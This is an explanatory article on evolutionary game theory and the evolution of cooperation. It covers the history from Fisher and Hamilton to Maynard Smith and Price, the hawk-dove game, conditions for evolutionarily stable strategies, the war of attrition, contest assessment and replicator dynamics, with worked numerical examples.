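# Evolutionary game theory and the evolution of cooperation: hawk-dove games, Hamilton's rule and their use in economics

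## Games, fitness and the problem of cooperation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which ways of behaving become more or less common according to how well they do against one another. Biologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how animals fight, why they help each other and why most species produce about as many males as females. The behaviour may be an instinct inherited from parents or a custom copied from neighbours, and nobody has to work out the best thing to do in either case. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since adopted the theory. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), is that its assumptions about rationality often suit social life better than those of traditional game theory.

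Much of the theory grew out of the difficulty of explaining why many animals take risks to help others, and why many hold back in fights where they could seriously harm their opponent. Natural selection spreads the traits of individuals that leave the most offspring, so on the face of it such traits should disappear.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game, in the mathematical sense, is any situation in which what each participant, or player, gets depends on what the others do as well. A strategy is a full rule for how to act, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does under a given combination of strategies. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines a game in similar terms, with a finite set of "pure" strategies for each player and a definite set of payments for every combination of them. Players may also use a mixed strategy, which picks among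 actions with fixed probabilities, as when a tax inspector audits at random.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two drivers who both keep left are in equilibrium, and so are two who both keep right. Rock-scissors-paper has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one throw, since at least one player could always do better with another. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which both players choose at random, making each throw a third of the time. Every throw then earns the same on average, so neither player gains by changing. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. It may have several, and the players may not like the one they are in.

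The usual reason for expecting players to reach an equilibrium is that each predicts what the others will do and chooses the best reply. Nash gave a second reason in his doctoral thesis but did not publish it at the time. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, quotes the passage, in which Nash imagines whole populations of participants who need not know the structure of the game or do any complex reasoning. They only learn from experience which strategies have higher payoffs. The average behaviour in each population then forms an equilibrium, and a mixed strategy can describe a population in which different people do different things. Biologists arrived at a similar idea independently.

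### Fitness as the payoff

In a biological game, an animal inherits its strategy rather than choosing it, and the payoff is the effect on its fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring or, more generally, of copies of the strategy passed on. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, scored fights between animals by what they added to reproductive success, counting the gain from winning, the damage from a serious injury and the time and energy wasted in a long contest. A strategy that earns more than the average makes up a larger share of the next generation. Differential reproduction thus takes the place of a rational player's reasoning, though it acts over many generations. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, replaces the criterion of rationality with that of "population dynamics and stability", and self-interest with Darwinian fitness.

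The scheme also applies to culture if we count imitators instead of offspring. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, therefore classes ordinary game theory as a model of reasoning, and evolutionary games, along with reinforcement learning, as models of adaptive updating.

Game theory is useful in biology when fitness is frequency-dependent, meaning that a trait's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. A thicker coat doesn't need this kind of analysis, because it keeps an animal warm whatever coats its neighbours have. The classic example of frequency dependence is the sex ratio, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher treated in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Northern elephant seals bear males and females in roughly equal numbers, even though most males never mate and most male births therefore seem wasted.

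Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 80 females and 20 males produce 160 young, the average female has 2 and the average male has 8. A parent who had a son can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from him as from a daughter. Any inherited tendency to bear sons will spread, making males more common and shrinking their advantage until it disappears at equal numbers. When males are in excess, the same argument favours daughters. This holds even though most male seals leave no young, because the few successful ones leave a great many and the parent's expectation is the average over all males. Fisher's own version was more general. Selection equalises the total resources that parents devote to each sex, so if a son took twice as much to raise as a daughter, the balance would be two daughters for every son.

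Fisher did not describe this argument as a game, and he was not the first to make it. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, found its core in the 1871 edition of Darwin's *Descent of Man*. Darwin removed it from the second edition in 1874, where he called the problem so intricate that it was safer to leave it to the future. *R. A. Fisher on J. A. Cobb's The problem of the sex-ratio* (2023) credits a 1914 paper by Cobb. The argument has the form of a game because whether a son or a daughter is the better investment depends on what other parents are producing. The outcome does not have to suit the species. A seal population with one male to every ten females could grow much faster than one with equal numbers, but selection would still push the sex ratio back towards equality.

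### Two games of cooperation

The simplest model of costly help is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates, paying a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, or defects and gives nothing, with b greater than c. Let b = 3 and c = 1. The payoffs to the player on the left are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators do better than two defectors, by 2 to 0. But a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the partner does, because defecting avoids the cost of cooperating and doesn't change what the partner gives. A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium.

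Evolution leads to the same outcome without any reasoning, provided that individuals meet at random. Suppose a fraction p of a large population cooperates. Everyone then has a chance p of meeting a cooperator and receiving 3, so a defector earns 3p on average and a cooperator 3p − 1. The gap is always 1, the cost of helping, whatever the value of p, so the cooperators' share falls in every generation until none are left. The average payoff in the whole population is 2p, so selection lowers it from nearly 2, when almost everyone cooperates, to 0. This result depends on random matching, which gives both types the same average benefit. If cooperators met one another more often than they would by chance, the two 3p terms would no longer cancel.

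Cooperation is easier in the stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's. A party of men is hunting deer, and each must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, but a man who sees a hare within reach will chase it without scruple. The address *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats this story as a prototype of the social contract. The book that grew out of it, also called *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2003), adds that nobody can catch a deer alone and that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else. In a two-player version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

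In the stag hunt, each hunter does best to make the same choice as the other. Hunting stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the other also hunts stag, but 0 rather than 3 if the other hunts hares. All-stag and all-hare are therefore both equilibria. All-stag is better for everyone, but a hunter gains on average by choosing stag only if the chance that the other will do the same is above three in four. The obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, whereas in the donation game even a player who is certain of the partner's help does better to give none.

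Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses two men in a rowing boat to show how small changes can turn one kind of problem into another. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, since a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has a pair of oars again but there is no dinner, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

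### Altruism and the good of the species

Biologists reserve the word altruism for the harder problem, acts that lower the actor's own lifetime fitness and raise someone else's. Gardner (2015), in *Hamilton's Rule*, distinguishes it from mutual benefit, where both gain, selfishness, where the actor gains at the other's expense, and spite, where both lose. Fitness is measured over a lifetime because a sacrifice today may bring a later benefit. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, points out that a parent can leave more adult offspring by feeding the young it already has than by saving its strength to produce others, so ordinary selection explains parental care. Likewise, an animal that backs out of a fight unhurt may have more to gain from next year's mating season than from this one contest. The payoffs in the donation game represent fitness, so they already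 include such later benefits, and a cooperator there is an altruist by this definition.

Until the 1960s, biologists commonly explained both restraint in fighting and help given to others as being good for the species or the group. Maynard Smith and Price give several examples of restraint. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but do not attack an opponent that has turned its unprotected side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel to fight. The accepted view, for which Maynard Smith and Price cite the biologist Julian Huxley, was that without such conventions many animals would be injured and the species would suffer. Hamilton's *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963) describes the corresponding explanation of help, that natural selection had favoured the most stable and cooperative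 groups. Hamilton had met this idea as an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Gardner presents Hamilton's early work as a reaction against it.

The benefit of peaceful contests to the species does not explain why animals yield, because an animal that never yields shares that benefit and also wins contests against those that do. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) reprints a 1969 passage in which J. S. Price, writing about the evolution of depression, raised this problem. Animals that never yield will win every ritual contest against animals that do, and winning brings a clear biological advantage, so he asked why yielding had not been "bred out of the population".

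A defender of the group explanation can reply that groups with more altruists will outgrow the rest. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to make this argument work in 1932 with a model of a population split into small tribes, each growing faster the more altruists it contained. He showed that the number of altruists could rise at first. Hamilton objected that their share of the tribe falls from the start, so their number must eventually fall too.

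The donation game illustrates the objection. If each member of a tribe leaves one copy of itself plus a tenth of its payoff, a tribe of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors becomes, on average, one of 52.5 cooperators and 57.5 defectors. The number of cooperators rises, but their share of the tribe, p, falls from 50 per cent to just under 48. Once p drops below a third, their average payoff of 3p − 1 turns negative and their number shrinks too. The only way Hamilton could see to prevent this was for tribes to break up and re-form from time to time in a way that concentrated altruists in some of them.

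His other objection was that group selection is slow. Selection among individuals acts with every birth and death, while selection among groups acts only when whole groups die out or multiply. Group selection is still possible despite both objections. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, observes that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability can evolve, including populations. Maynard Smith and Price allowed that group selection might produce adaptations in "rather special circumstances", but doubted that it could account for elaborate restraint in so many species. Benefit to the group was no longer a sufficient explanation for help or restraint, and anyone who wanted to explain such behaviour had to show how it could persist in competition with alternatives within the group.

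### From 1961 to 1973

*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Lewontin, 1961) was the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology. In its model, the player is a whole population, the opponent is nature, and the payoff is the population's chance of surviving another generation. The best strategy is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The model does not include competition among members of the population.

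Hamilton proposed an explanation for altruism in a 1963 letter of just over two pages. He argued that a gene for costly help can spread if those who receive the help are likely enough to carry the gene too, a condition now called Hamilton's rule. He had written the long version first. According to Gardner, the biologist John Maynard Smith, then an anonymous reviewer, asked him to split it into two articles. While that dragged on, Hamilton sent a summary to *Nature*, which rejected it at once, and *The American Naturalist* then published it as the 1963 letter. The long version came out in 1964 and introduced inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives along with its own reproduction.

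George Price, no relation of J. S. Price, left an engineering job at IBM at 44 and moved to London to work on evolutionary genetics. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave a new mathematical treatment of selection in general, whose central equation ties the change in any trait to its statistical association with fitness. Hamilton used it that same year to put his own theory on a broader footing. Price had also written a paper on antlers and animal combat. By his own account, which Frank quotes, *Nature* accepted it in February 1969 on condition that he shorten it, and he never sent it back. (Sigmund dates the submission to 1970.)

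Maynard Smith had refereed that paper too. During three months in Chicago he worked out a formal definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. He introduced it in a 1972 essay on fighting and wrote of the underlying idea that "the credit should go to Dr Price and not to me". Their 1973 article in *Nature* made the concept widely known. Price had by then become intensely religious and refused to use the word "dove", so the peaceful animal in the article is a mouse.

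## The hawk-dove game and evolutionary stability

### The 1973 simulation

Maynard Smith and Price set out to show that restrained fighting can persist even when selection acts only on individuals. In an interview, Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, Maynard Smith recalled that the problem could not be solved on paper, so he taught himself some programming and simulated the contests.

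In the simulation two equally strong animals take turns. At each move an animal can use a conventional tactic, such as wrestling, or a dangerous one, such as biting, or it can retreat and lose. Each dangerous move has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. Winning is worth 60 points and a serious injury costs 100. A dangerous move that does no serious harm still leaves a scratch, which costs 2. Uninjured animals also gain up to 20 points for the time and energy they save when a contest is short. There are five strategies:

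- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent does.
- Hawk uses nothing but dangerous tactics until it is injured or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, but retreats from one that keeps attacking.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then attacks in return.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that it tries an unprovoked attack on about one move in twenty and presses on if the opponent does not hit back.

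The computer played 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Hawk | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
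| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Each column gives the five strategies' average payoffs against the strategy at its head, and so shows how they would fare in a population made up almost entirely of that strategy. In the Hawk column, a hawk averages −19.5. It has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 100, which comes to −20 before small adjustments for scratches and time. A mouse earns 19.5 there by leaving at once, and a bully earns 4.9, so both would spread among hawks. Hawks and bullies would also spread among mice, since they earn 80 there while the mice earn 29. Hawks would spread among bullies too, earning 74.6 to the bullies' 41.5.

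In the Retaliator column, no strategy scores more than Retaliator's own 29.0, although Mouse equals it. Hawks average −18.1 there because every opponent fights back. Prober-Retaliator nearly has the top score in its own column, only 1.2 points behind Retaliator. Probing is an advantage only against mice, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator would become more common than Retaliator once mice made up more than 7 per cent of the population. They thought this quite possible in nature, since young, old and sick animals may behave like mice whatever their genes.

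The result holds for moderate changes in the numbers but not for extreme ones. If a dangerous move injures the opponent 90 per cent of the time instead of 10, the animal that strikes first usually wins, and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also does best if retreating unhurt lowers fitness as much as a serious injury does, as it would for an animal whose lifetime reproduction depends entirely on a single fight.

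Animals in roughly that position do fight to the death. At most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, and the queens kill one another even though they are probably relatives. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge to mate with. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude from such cases that an animal's prospects after a defeat matter more than the threat of retaliation. They think the retaliator idea came from theories of nuclear deterrence, which Price knew well. He had a contract for a book on the Cold War.

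### From five strategies to two

Most introductions to the subject now start with a simpler game, hawk-dove, and many of them attribute it to the 1973 paper, which has no two-strategy game. In another interview, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith remembered inventing hawk-dove in Chicago, when the Vietnam War had made the words "hawk" and "dove" popular. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the game's payoffs under the heading "Hawks" and "Doves".

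The game reduces the whole exchange of moves to one choice. A hawk escalates and carries on until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. The resource is worth V and an injury costs C. Two hawks are equally likely to win or to be hurt, and two doves are equally likely to win, at no cost to either. The payoffs to the animal on the left, with their values for V = 2 and C = 4, are:

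| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

Suppose a fraction p of the population are hawks. A hawk then earns −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p, on average, and a dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/2. Hawks do better than doves when p is below 1/2 and worse when it is above, so selection pushes the population back towards an even split. The same calculation with V and C in place of the numbers gives a stable share of hawks of V/C, so hawks become rarer as injuries become more severe relative to the prize. If V is greater than C, a hawk does better than a dove against either opponent, and the whole population becomes hawks.

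At the even split every animal earns 0.5 on average, whereas in a population of doves every animal would earn 1. A quarter of all contests are between two hawks, and one of them loses 4 each time, which lowers the average over all contests by half a point per contestant. A population of doves would not last, because the first hawk to appear in it would earn 2. Individual selection in the hawk-dove game produces some restraint, but less than would be best for the species, as noted in a review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book in the London Review of Books.

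The hawk-dove game leaves out most of what happens in a real fight, and biologists complained about this from the start. Grodwohl and Parker (2023) report in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* that Magnus Enquist, who later built a more realistic model, was at first extremely critical of the game and only gradually came to value it as an aid to clear thinking.

### The two conditions for stability

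To test whether a strategy resists every rare alternative, and so is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), let E(S, T) be the payoff to an animal that uses strategy S against an opponent that uses T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of these conditions holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

While T is rare, almost every opponent uses S, so a strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against S. If S and T do equally well against S, T can increase by chance until its users begin to meet one another. The second condition therefore requires S to do better against T than T does against itself.

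The stability of the hawk-dove mixture depends entirely on the second condition. Let M be the strategy of escalating half the time. Hawks, doves and every mixture of the two, including M, earn 0.5 against M. But M earns −0.5 against a hawk, where another hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a dove, where another dove would earn 1. Against a mutant that escalates with probability q, M earns 2(q − 1/2)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive for every q except 1/2, so M is an ESS.

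Hawk and dove behaviour may be equally common because every animal escalates in half its contests, or because half the animals are hawks all their lives and the other half doves. Which of these is true makes little difference when there are only two pure strategies. Maynard Smith and Parker warn that when there are more, the conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy are neither necessary nor sufficient for a population of fixed types to be stable, though they seem to be a good guide.

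Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, since neither condition allows a mutant to do better against S than S does. The reverse is not true, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two players get 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each otherwise. If both choose B, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. But B is not an ESS, because a few A-players in a population of B-players get 1 against B-players, just as B-players do, and 2 when they meet each other.

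If anyone who deviates from a shared strategy is strictly worse off, the first condition holds and the strategy is an ESS. Defection in the donation game meets this condition. Both stag and hare meet it in the stag hunt, so a game can have more than one ESS. The definition guarantees resistance only to small invasions. Hare hunters can take over a population of stag hunters if they start out as more than a quarter of it.

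The hawk-dove game has two more Nash equilibria, in which one player is a hawk and the other a dove. The hawk would get 1 instead of 2 by switching, and the dove would get −1 instead of 0. Some reference works omit these equilibria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia wrongly states that the game has none in pure strategies. Neither equilibrium is an ESS of the game as it stands, because an ESS is one strategy for the whole population and two identical animals have no way to determine which of them should be the hawk. A visible difference between them, such as which one arrived first, could determine their roles.

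Some games have no ESS. In rock-scissors-paper, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only candidate is the equilibrium strategy of making each throw a third of the time. Always throwing rock earns 0 against this mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. Against rock, the mixture wins, loses and draws equally often, so it earns 0, the same as rock earns against rock. The mixture therefore fails the second condition, which requires it to do better against rock than rock does.

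In an appendix to Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), the mathematician John Haigh investigated how common such cases are. He proved that, leaving aside trivial ties, every game with two strategies has an ESS, but he constructed a game with three strategies that has none. A simulated population that played a game without an ESS cycled and never settled.

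Retaliator in the 1973 simulation also fails the full test. Retaliators and mice earn 29.0 against themselves and each other, because neither ever attacks first, so the second condition fails as it does for rock. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) point out in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* that mice can therefore accumulate by chance among retaliators until the aggressive types can return. On the figures in the table, bullies can spread once about a quarter of the population are mice.

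In 1975 the geneticists Gale and Eaves found a second problem, which was that a mixture of hawks and bullies is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the correction. With the payoffs in the table, the mixture balances at about 58 per cent hawks and 42 per cent bullies, where both earn about 20.4, compared with 19.5 for a mouse and 11.4 for a retaliator. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found that adjusting the payoffs to make Retaliator properly stable also produced a rival mixture of hawks and bullies. Species with the same weapons and prizes can therefore evolve either restrained fighting or bullying, depending on how their ancestors behaved. The simulation showed that individual selection can maintain restraint, but not that it will usually produce it.

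### The war of attrition

In the hawk-dove game, two doves settle a contest without spending time or energy, but the game does not specify how. If neither animal can or will hurt the other, the one that keeps displaying longer wins. Maynard Smith analysed such contests in 1974, in a model now called the war of attrition. The prize is worth v, and each animal has a limit on the time and energy it will spend before giving up. The animal with the higher limit wins, but both spend only the lower limit, since the contest ends as soon as the first animal leaves.

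No fixed limit is stable. If everyone had the same one, a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every contest and lose almost nothing by the extra wait. But limits cannot keep rising, because once the common limit is above v/2, the average contestant loses more than it gains, and a mutant that leaves at once does better.

A stable population must therefore have varying limits, spread out so that no limit earns more than another. Imagine an animal deciding whether to stay until the cost has risen by a further small amount d. Staying costs d, and it gains v if the opponent gives up in that interval. The two balance if the chance of the opponent's giving up is d/v, however long the contest has already lasted. A constant rate of giving up produces an exponential distribution, in which the density of limits at x is

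p(x) = (1/v) exp(−x/v).

The average limit is v, and about 37 per cent of animals have a higher one. Every fixed limit earns the same against this mixture, so the mixture's stability again depends on the second condition. Against a mutant with fixed limit m, the mixture earns 2v exp(−m/v) − v, while the mutant earns v/2 − m against its own kind. The mixture's payoff is larger for every m, so the mixture is an ESS.

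The average payoff is zero, because each animal has an even chance of winning v and loses v/2 on average by competing. Maynard Smith argued that this does not mean a population competing for food burns all the energy it eats, because v measures only the difference between winning and losing. The loser can look for another food item, so v is what it would use up in that search. The outcome is still wasteful, and the group would do better if contests ended after a very short random time.

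The model predicts that contests will vary greatly in length and that animals will not reveal how long they intend to stay. An animal that showed it was about to leave would encourage its opponent to wait, and opponents would ignore a promise to stay forever if every animal could make it. Fights between Siamese fighting fish fit both predictions fairly well. The fights vary widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behave alike until close to the end.

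Other evidence fits the second prediction less well. Leimar and McNamara describe observations that more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats. They also cite a model by Enquist in which such signals can be honest, because a poorly motivated animal that exaggerates may provoke an attack from a highly motivated one.

Male dung flies provide the best-known test of the predicted distribution. They wait at cow pats for females, which arrive most often while the dung is fresh. How long a male should stay depends on how long his rivals stay, since a stale pat is worth waiting at if everyone else has left. Maynard Smith and Parker report that males leave at a roughly constant rate, as the theory predicts, and that those that leave early seem to get as many matings as those that leave late. The first finding, an exponential distribution of waiting times, would be weak evidence without the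 second. Grodwohl and Parker recall that the lengths of males' struggles over females also roughly fitted the war of attrition, but that further work showed the contests were unequal and favoured the male already in possession.

### Assessing an opponent's strength

The simulation, the hawk-dove game and the basic war of attrition all assume evenly matched contestants. Geoff Parker had watched many fights between dung flies, in which one male was usually larger or already held the female, and by 1973 he had drafted a theory of contests based on such differences. He called an animal's fighting ability its resource-holding power. He thought animals fight to find out how they compare in strength and in what they stand to gain, and that each gives up when continuing would do it more harm than good. Maynard Smith and Price had noted that a good wrestler is probably also dangerous when it bites,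 so a harmless trial of strength gives each animal useful information, but they left this out of their model.

Parker and Maynard Smith then added differences in strength to the hawk-dove game. In the simplest version, both animals know which is larger, and the larger wins an escalated fight with probability x, between a half and one. If injury reduces fitness more than the prize increases it, it is stable for the larger animal to escalate and the smaller to retreat without a fight, even when size is a poor guide to who would win.

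With V = 2 and C = 4, however, the reverse rule, in which the smaller animal escalates and the larger retreats, is also stable if x is below two thirds. It is stable because a large mutant that refused to retreat would meet an opponent ready to fight and would run too high a risk of injury. Maynard Smith and Parker called this the paradoxical strategy and doubted that it was common in nature, partly because the model assumes that animals never misjudge size.

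They next allowed for mistakes in judging size. If a third of all estimates are wrong and large animals always beat small ones, escalating against an opponent that looks smaller and displaying to one that looks larger is stable for any cost of injury between about a fifth of the prize and eighteen times the prize. The paradoxical strategy is then never stable. Against an opponent that looks equal, an animal should escalate a fifth of the time if V = 2 and C = 4. Some fights now occur, mainly because animals misjudge each other or find each other evenly matched.

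Animals may also learn about each other during the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in a series of rounds. The prize is worth 10, and losing successive rounds costs a ram 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rams know how often the stronger ram wins a round, but not which of them is stronger. If the stronger ram wins every round, the stable rule is to retreat after losing the first. If it wins 70 per cent of them, the stable rule is to retreat after losing the third. If the rams are equal, they learn nothing from losing a round, and the stable population is a mixture in which 28 per cent give up after losing the first round and 72 per cent after losing the fourth.

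Enquist and Olof Leimar developed this idea into the sequential assessment game, in which each bout gives both animals another imperfect measurement of their relative strength. The model predicts that fights will last longest between equals, and that animals will use undemanding but uninformative displays before demanding, informative ones. Enquist tested the model on males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* in aquaria, and the results agreed well with its predictions. In some other species, contests do not divide into clear phases.

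If opponents judge one another by appearance, an animal benefits from looking stronger than it is. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, a mane or crest that adds to apparent size will spread as long as opponents cannot tell it from real bulk. The ability to detect the bluff may then evolve, but it is less likely to spread where injuries are serious, because an animal that detects a bluff must still risk a fight to benefit. Maynard Smith and Price had suggested that animals might gain in a similar way from seeming reckless, since the best response to a hawk is to leave. They thought this might explain musth, a periodic state of aggression in male elephants that makes other elephants keep away. During musth, a dark secretion that is hard to fake runs down the male's face.

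All these models treat strength as given. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) let it evolve along with behaviour, so selection also shapes the chance of winning a fight and the fitness lost in a defeat.

It is less certain that animals compare themselves with their opponents. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes contests between male damselflies with unequal reserves of fat, a measure of their strength. The weaker male gave way in more than 90 per cent of them, as the theory predicts, but contests between closely matched males were no longer than the rest. This could happen if each male carried on until his own reserves ran low, without judging his rival's. Leimar and McNamara accept that mutual assessment may be an unrealistic assumption for many species, and say that game theorists have yet to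 explore the alternatives.

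## Replicator dynamics

The test for an ESS covers only a few invaders in an otherwise uniform population. It does not show how a population changes when several strategies are common at the start, or whether it settles down. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, addressed this with an equation for how each strategy's share changes over time. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) write in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

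### From one generation to the next

Suppose a population contains several types of individual, each with its own strategy, and let x_i be the share of type i. An individual of type i leaves w_i copies of itself in the next generation on average, and the average over the whole population is w̄. The number of type-i individuals is then multiplied by w_i and the size of the population by w̄, so the new share is

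x_i′ = x_i w_i / w̄.

Suppose, as in the example of the tribe, that each animal leaves one copy of itself plus a tenth of its payoff. If 20 per cent of the animals in the hawk-dove game are hawks, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.8. Hawks multiply by 1.14, doves by 1.08 and the whole population by 1.092, so the hawks' share rises to 0.2 × 1.14/1.092, or 20.9 per cent.

This update suits annual insects, whose generations do not overlap. In many other species births and deaths happen all the time, and the step from one generation to the next has to shrink. Over a short interval h, let each individual of type i leave 1 + h f_i copies, where f_i is its payoff per unit of time and f̄ is the population average. Putting this into the update, subtracting the old share and dividing by h gives

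(x_i′ − x_i)/h = x_i (f_i − f̄)/(1 + h f̄).

As h approaches zero, the left side becomes a rate of change and the denominator on the right becomes 1. The result is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A strategy that earns more than the average gains ground, and its share grows in proportion to the size of its advantage.

The derivation assumes that the population is so large that luck in births and deaths averages out and shares change smoothly. Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma (2024), in *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, give conditions under which the equation is the limit of a sequence of random processes in which individuals interact. The derivation also assumes that individuals meet at random, so that f_i is the average of type i's payoffs against each type, weighted by that type's share.

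The replicator equation assumes that strategies are inherited exactly. Taylor and Jonker derived it for organisms with a single set of genes, whose offspring always use the parent's strategy, but the same equation can also arise when people imitate more successful neighbours. It also assumes no mutation, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, however well it would do. Finally, Taylor and Jonker set the growth rate equal to the payoff. They chose this as the simplest link between the two and warned that other links might lead to different conclusions about stability.

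### Three games

When there are only two strategies and the first has share x, its advantage over the average is 1 − x times its advantage over the other strategy. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2).

The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the difference in payoff alone determines the direction of change. The factor affects the speed of change, which is slow when either type is rare because there are few individuals of that type to multiply or disappear.

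In the donation game, cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors, so their share x follows dx/dt = −x(1 − x). The ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators has 50 per cent after 4.6 units and 1 per cent after 9.2. The benefit b does not appear in the equation, so raising it from 3 to 300 would not slow the decline, but halving the cost would double the time it takes.

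In the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, a hawk earns 2 − 3x and a dove 1 − x, so the share of hawks follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

As before, every population that contains both types moves towards an even split, but the equation also gives the speed. A population that starts with 10 per cent hawks reaches 40 per cent after about 3.8 units of time and 49 per cent after another 4.6. One that starts with 90 per cent hawks approaches the even split at the same speed. A population of only hawks or only doves also stays as it is, but adding a single animal of the missing type is enough to move it away from that state.

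In the stag hunt, a stag hunter earns 4x and a hare hunter earns 3, where x is the share of stag hunters, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). The rest point at x = 3/4 is unstable, so the population moves toward joint stag hunting only if it starts above three quarters, which is a quarter of the possible starting shares. A population that follows this equation never crosses the threshold, but a run of chance events could carry a finite population across it, and economists have used this possibility to choose between equilibria.

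Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, leaving aside ties, a game with two strategies has only three possible outcomes: one strategy wins from every mixed start, the two coexist, or the winner depends on the initial shares.

### Cycles

With three strategies, a population can keep changing forever. In rock-scissors-paper, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a population with too much rock favours paper, which then favours scissors, which favours rock again. The average payoff is always zero, because every win is someone else's loss. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts at 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a product of 0.03, so it can never reach equal thirds, where the product is 0.037. It goes round a closed loop instead. The Nash equilibrium of equal thirds is the population's exact average over a full circuit, but not its state at any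 particular time.

Small changes in the payoffs turn the loop into a spiral. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the population spirals in to equal thirds. If it adds less, the population spirals outwards, getting ever closer to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this the simplest example in which a Nash equilibrium need not describe the outcome of the dynamics.

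Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a 1981 proof that a game with three strategies cannot have a limit cycle, a single loop that attracts populations from nearby. Taylor and Jonker believed that such a game could have one. With four strategies, limit cycles do occur, and numerical simulations also produce chaos.

Side-blotched lizards in California are a natural example of rock-scissors-paper. Aggressive males with orange throats hold large territories with many females. Yellow males resemble females and mate secretly in those territories. Blue males guard their mates against yellow males but lose to orange ones. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (2017), Friedman, Magnani and colleagues fitted the generation-by-generation form of the replicator equation to yearly counts of one natural population from 1990 to 2013. They also used three populations they had founded in 1999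 with laboratory-bred lizards, making a different colour most common in each.

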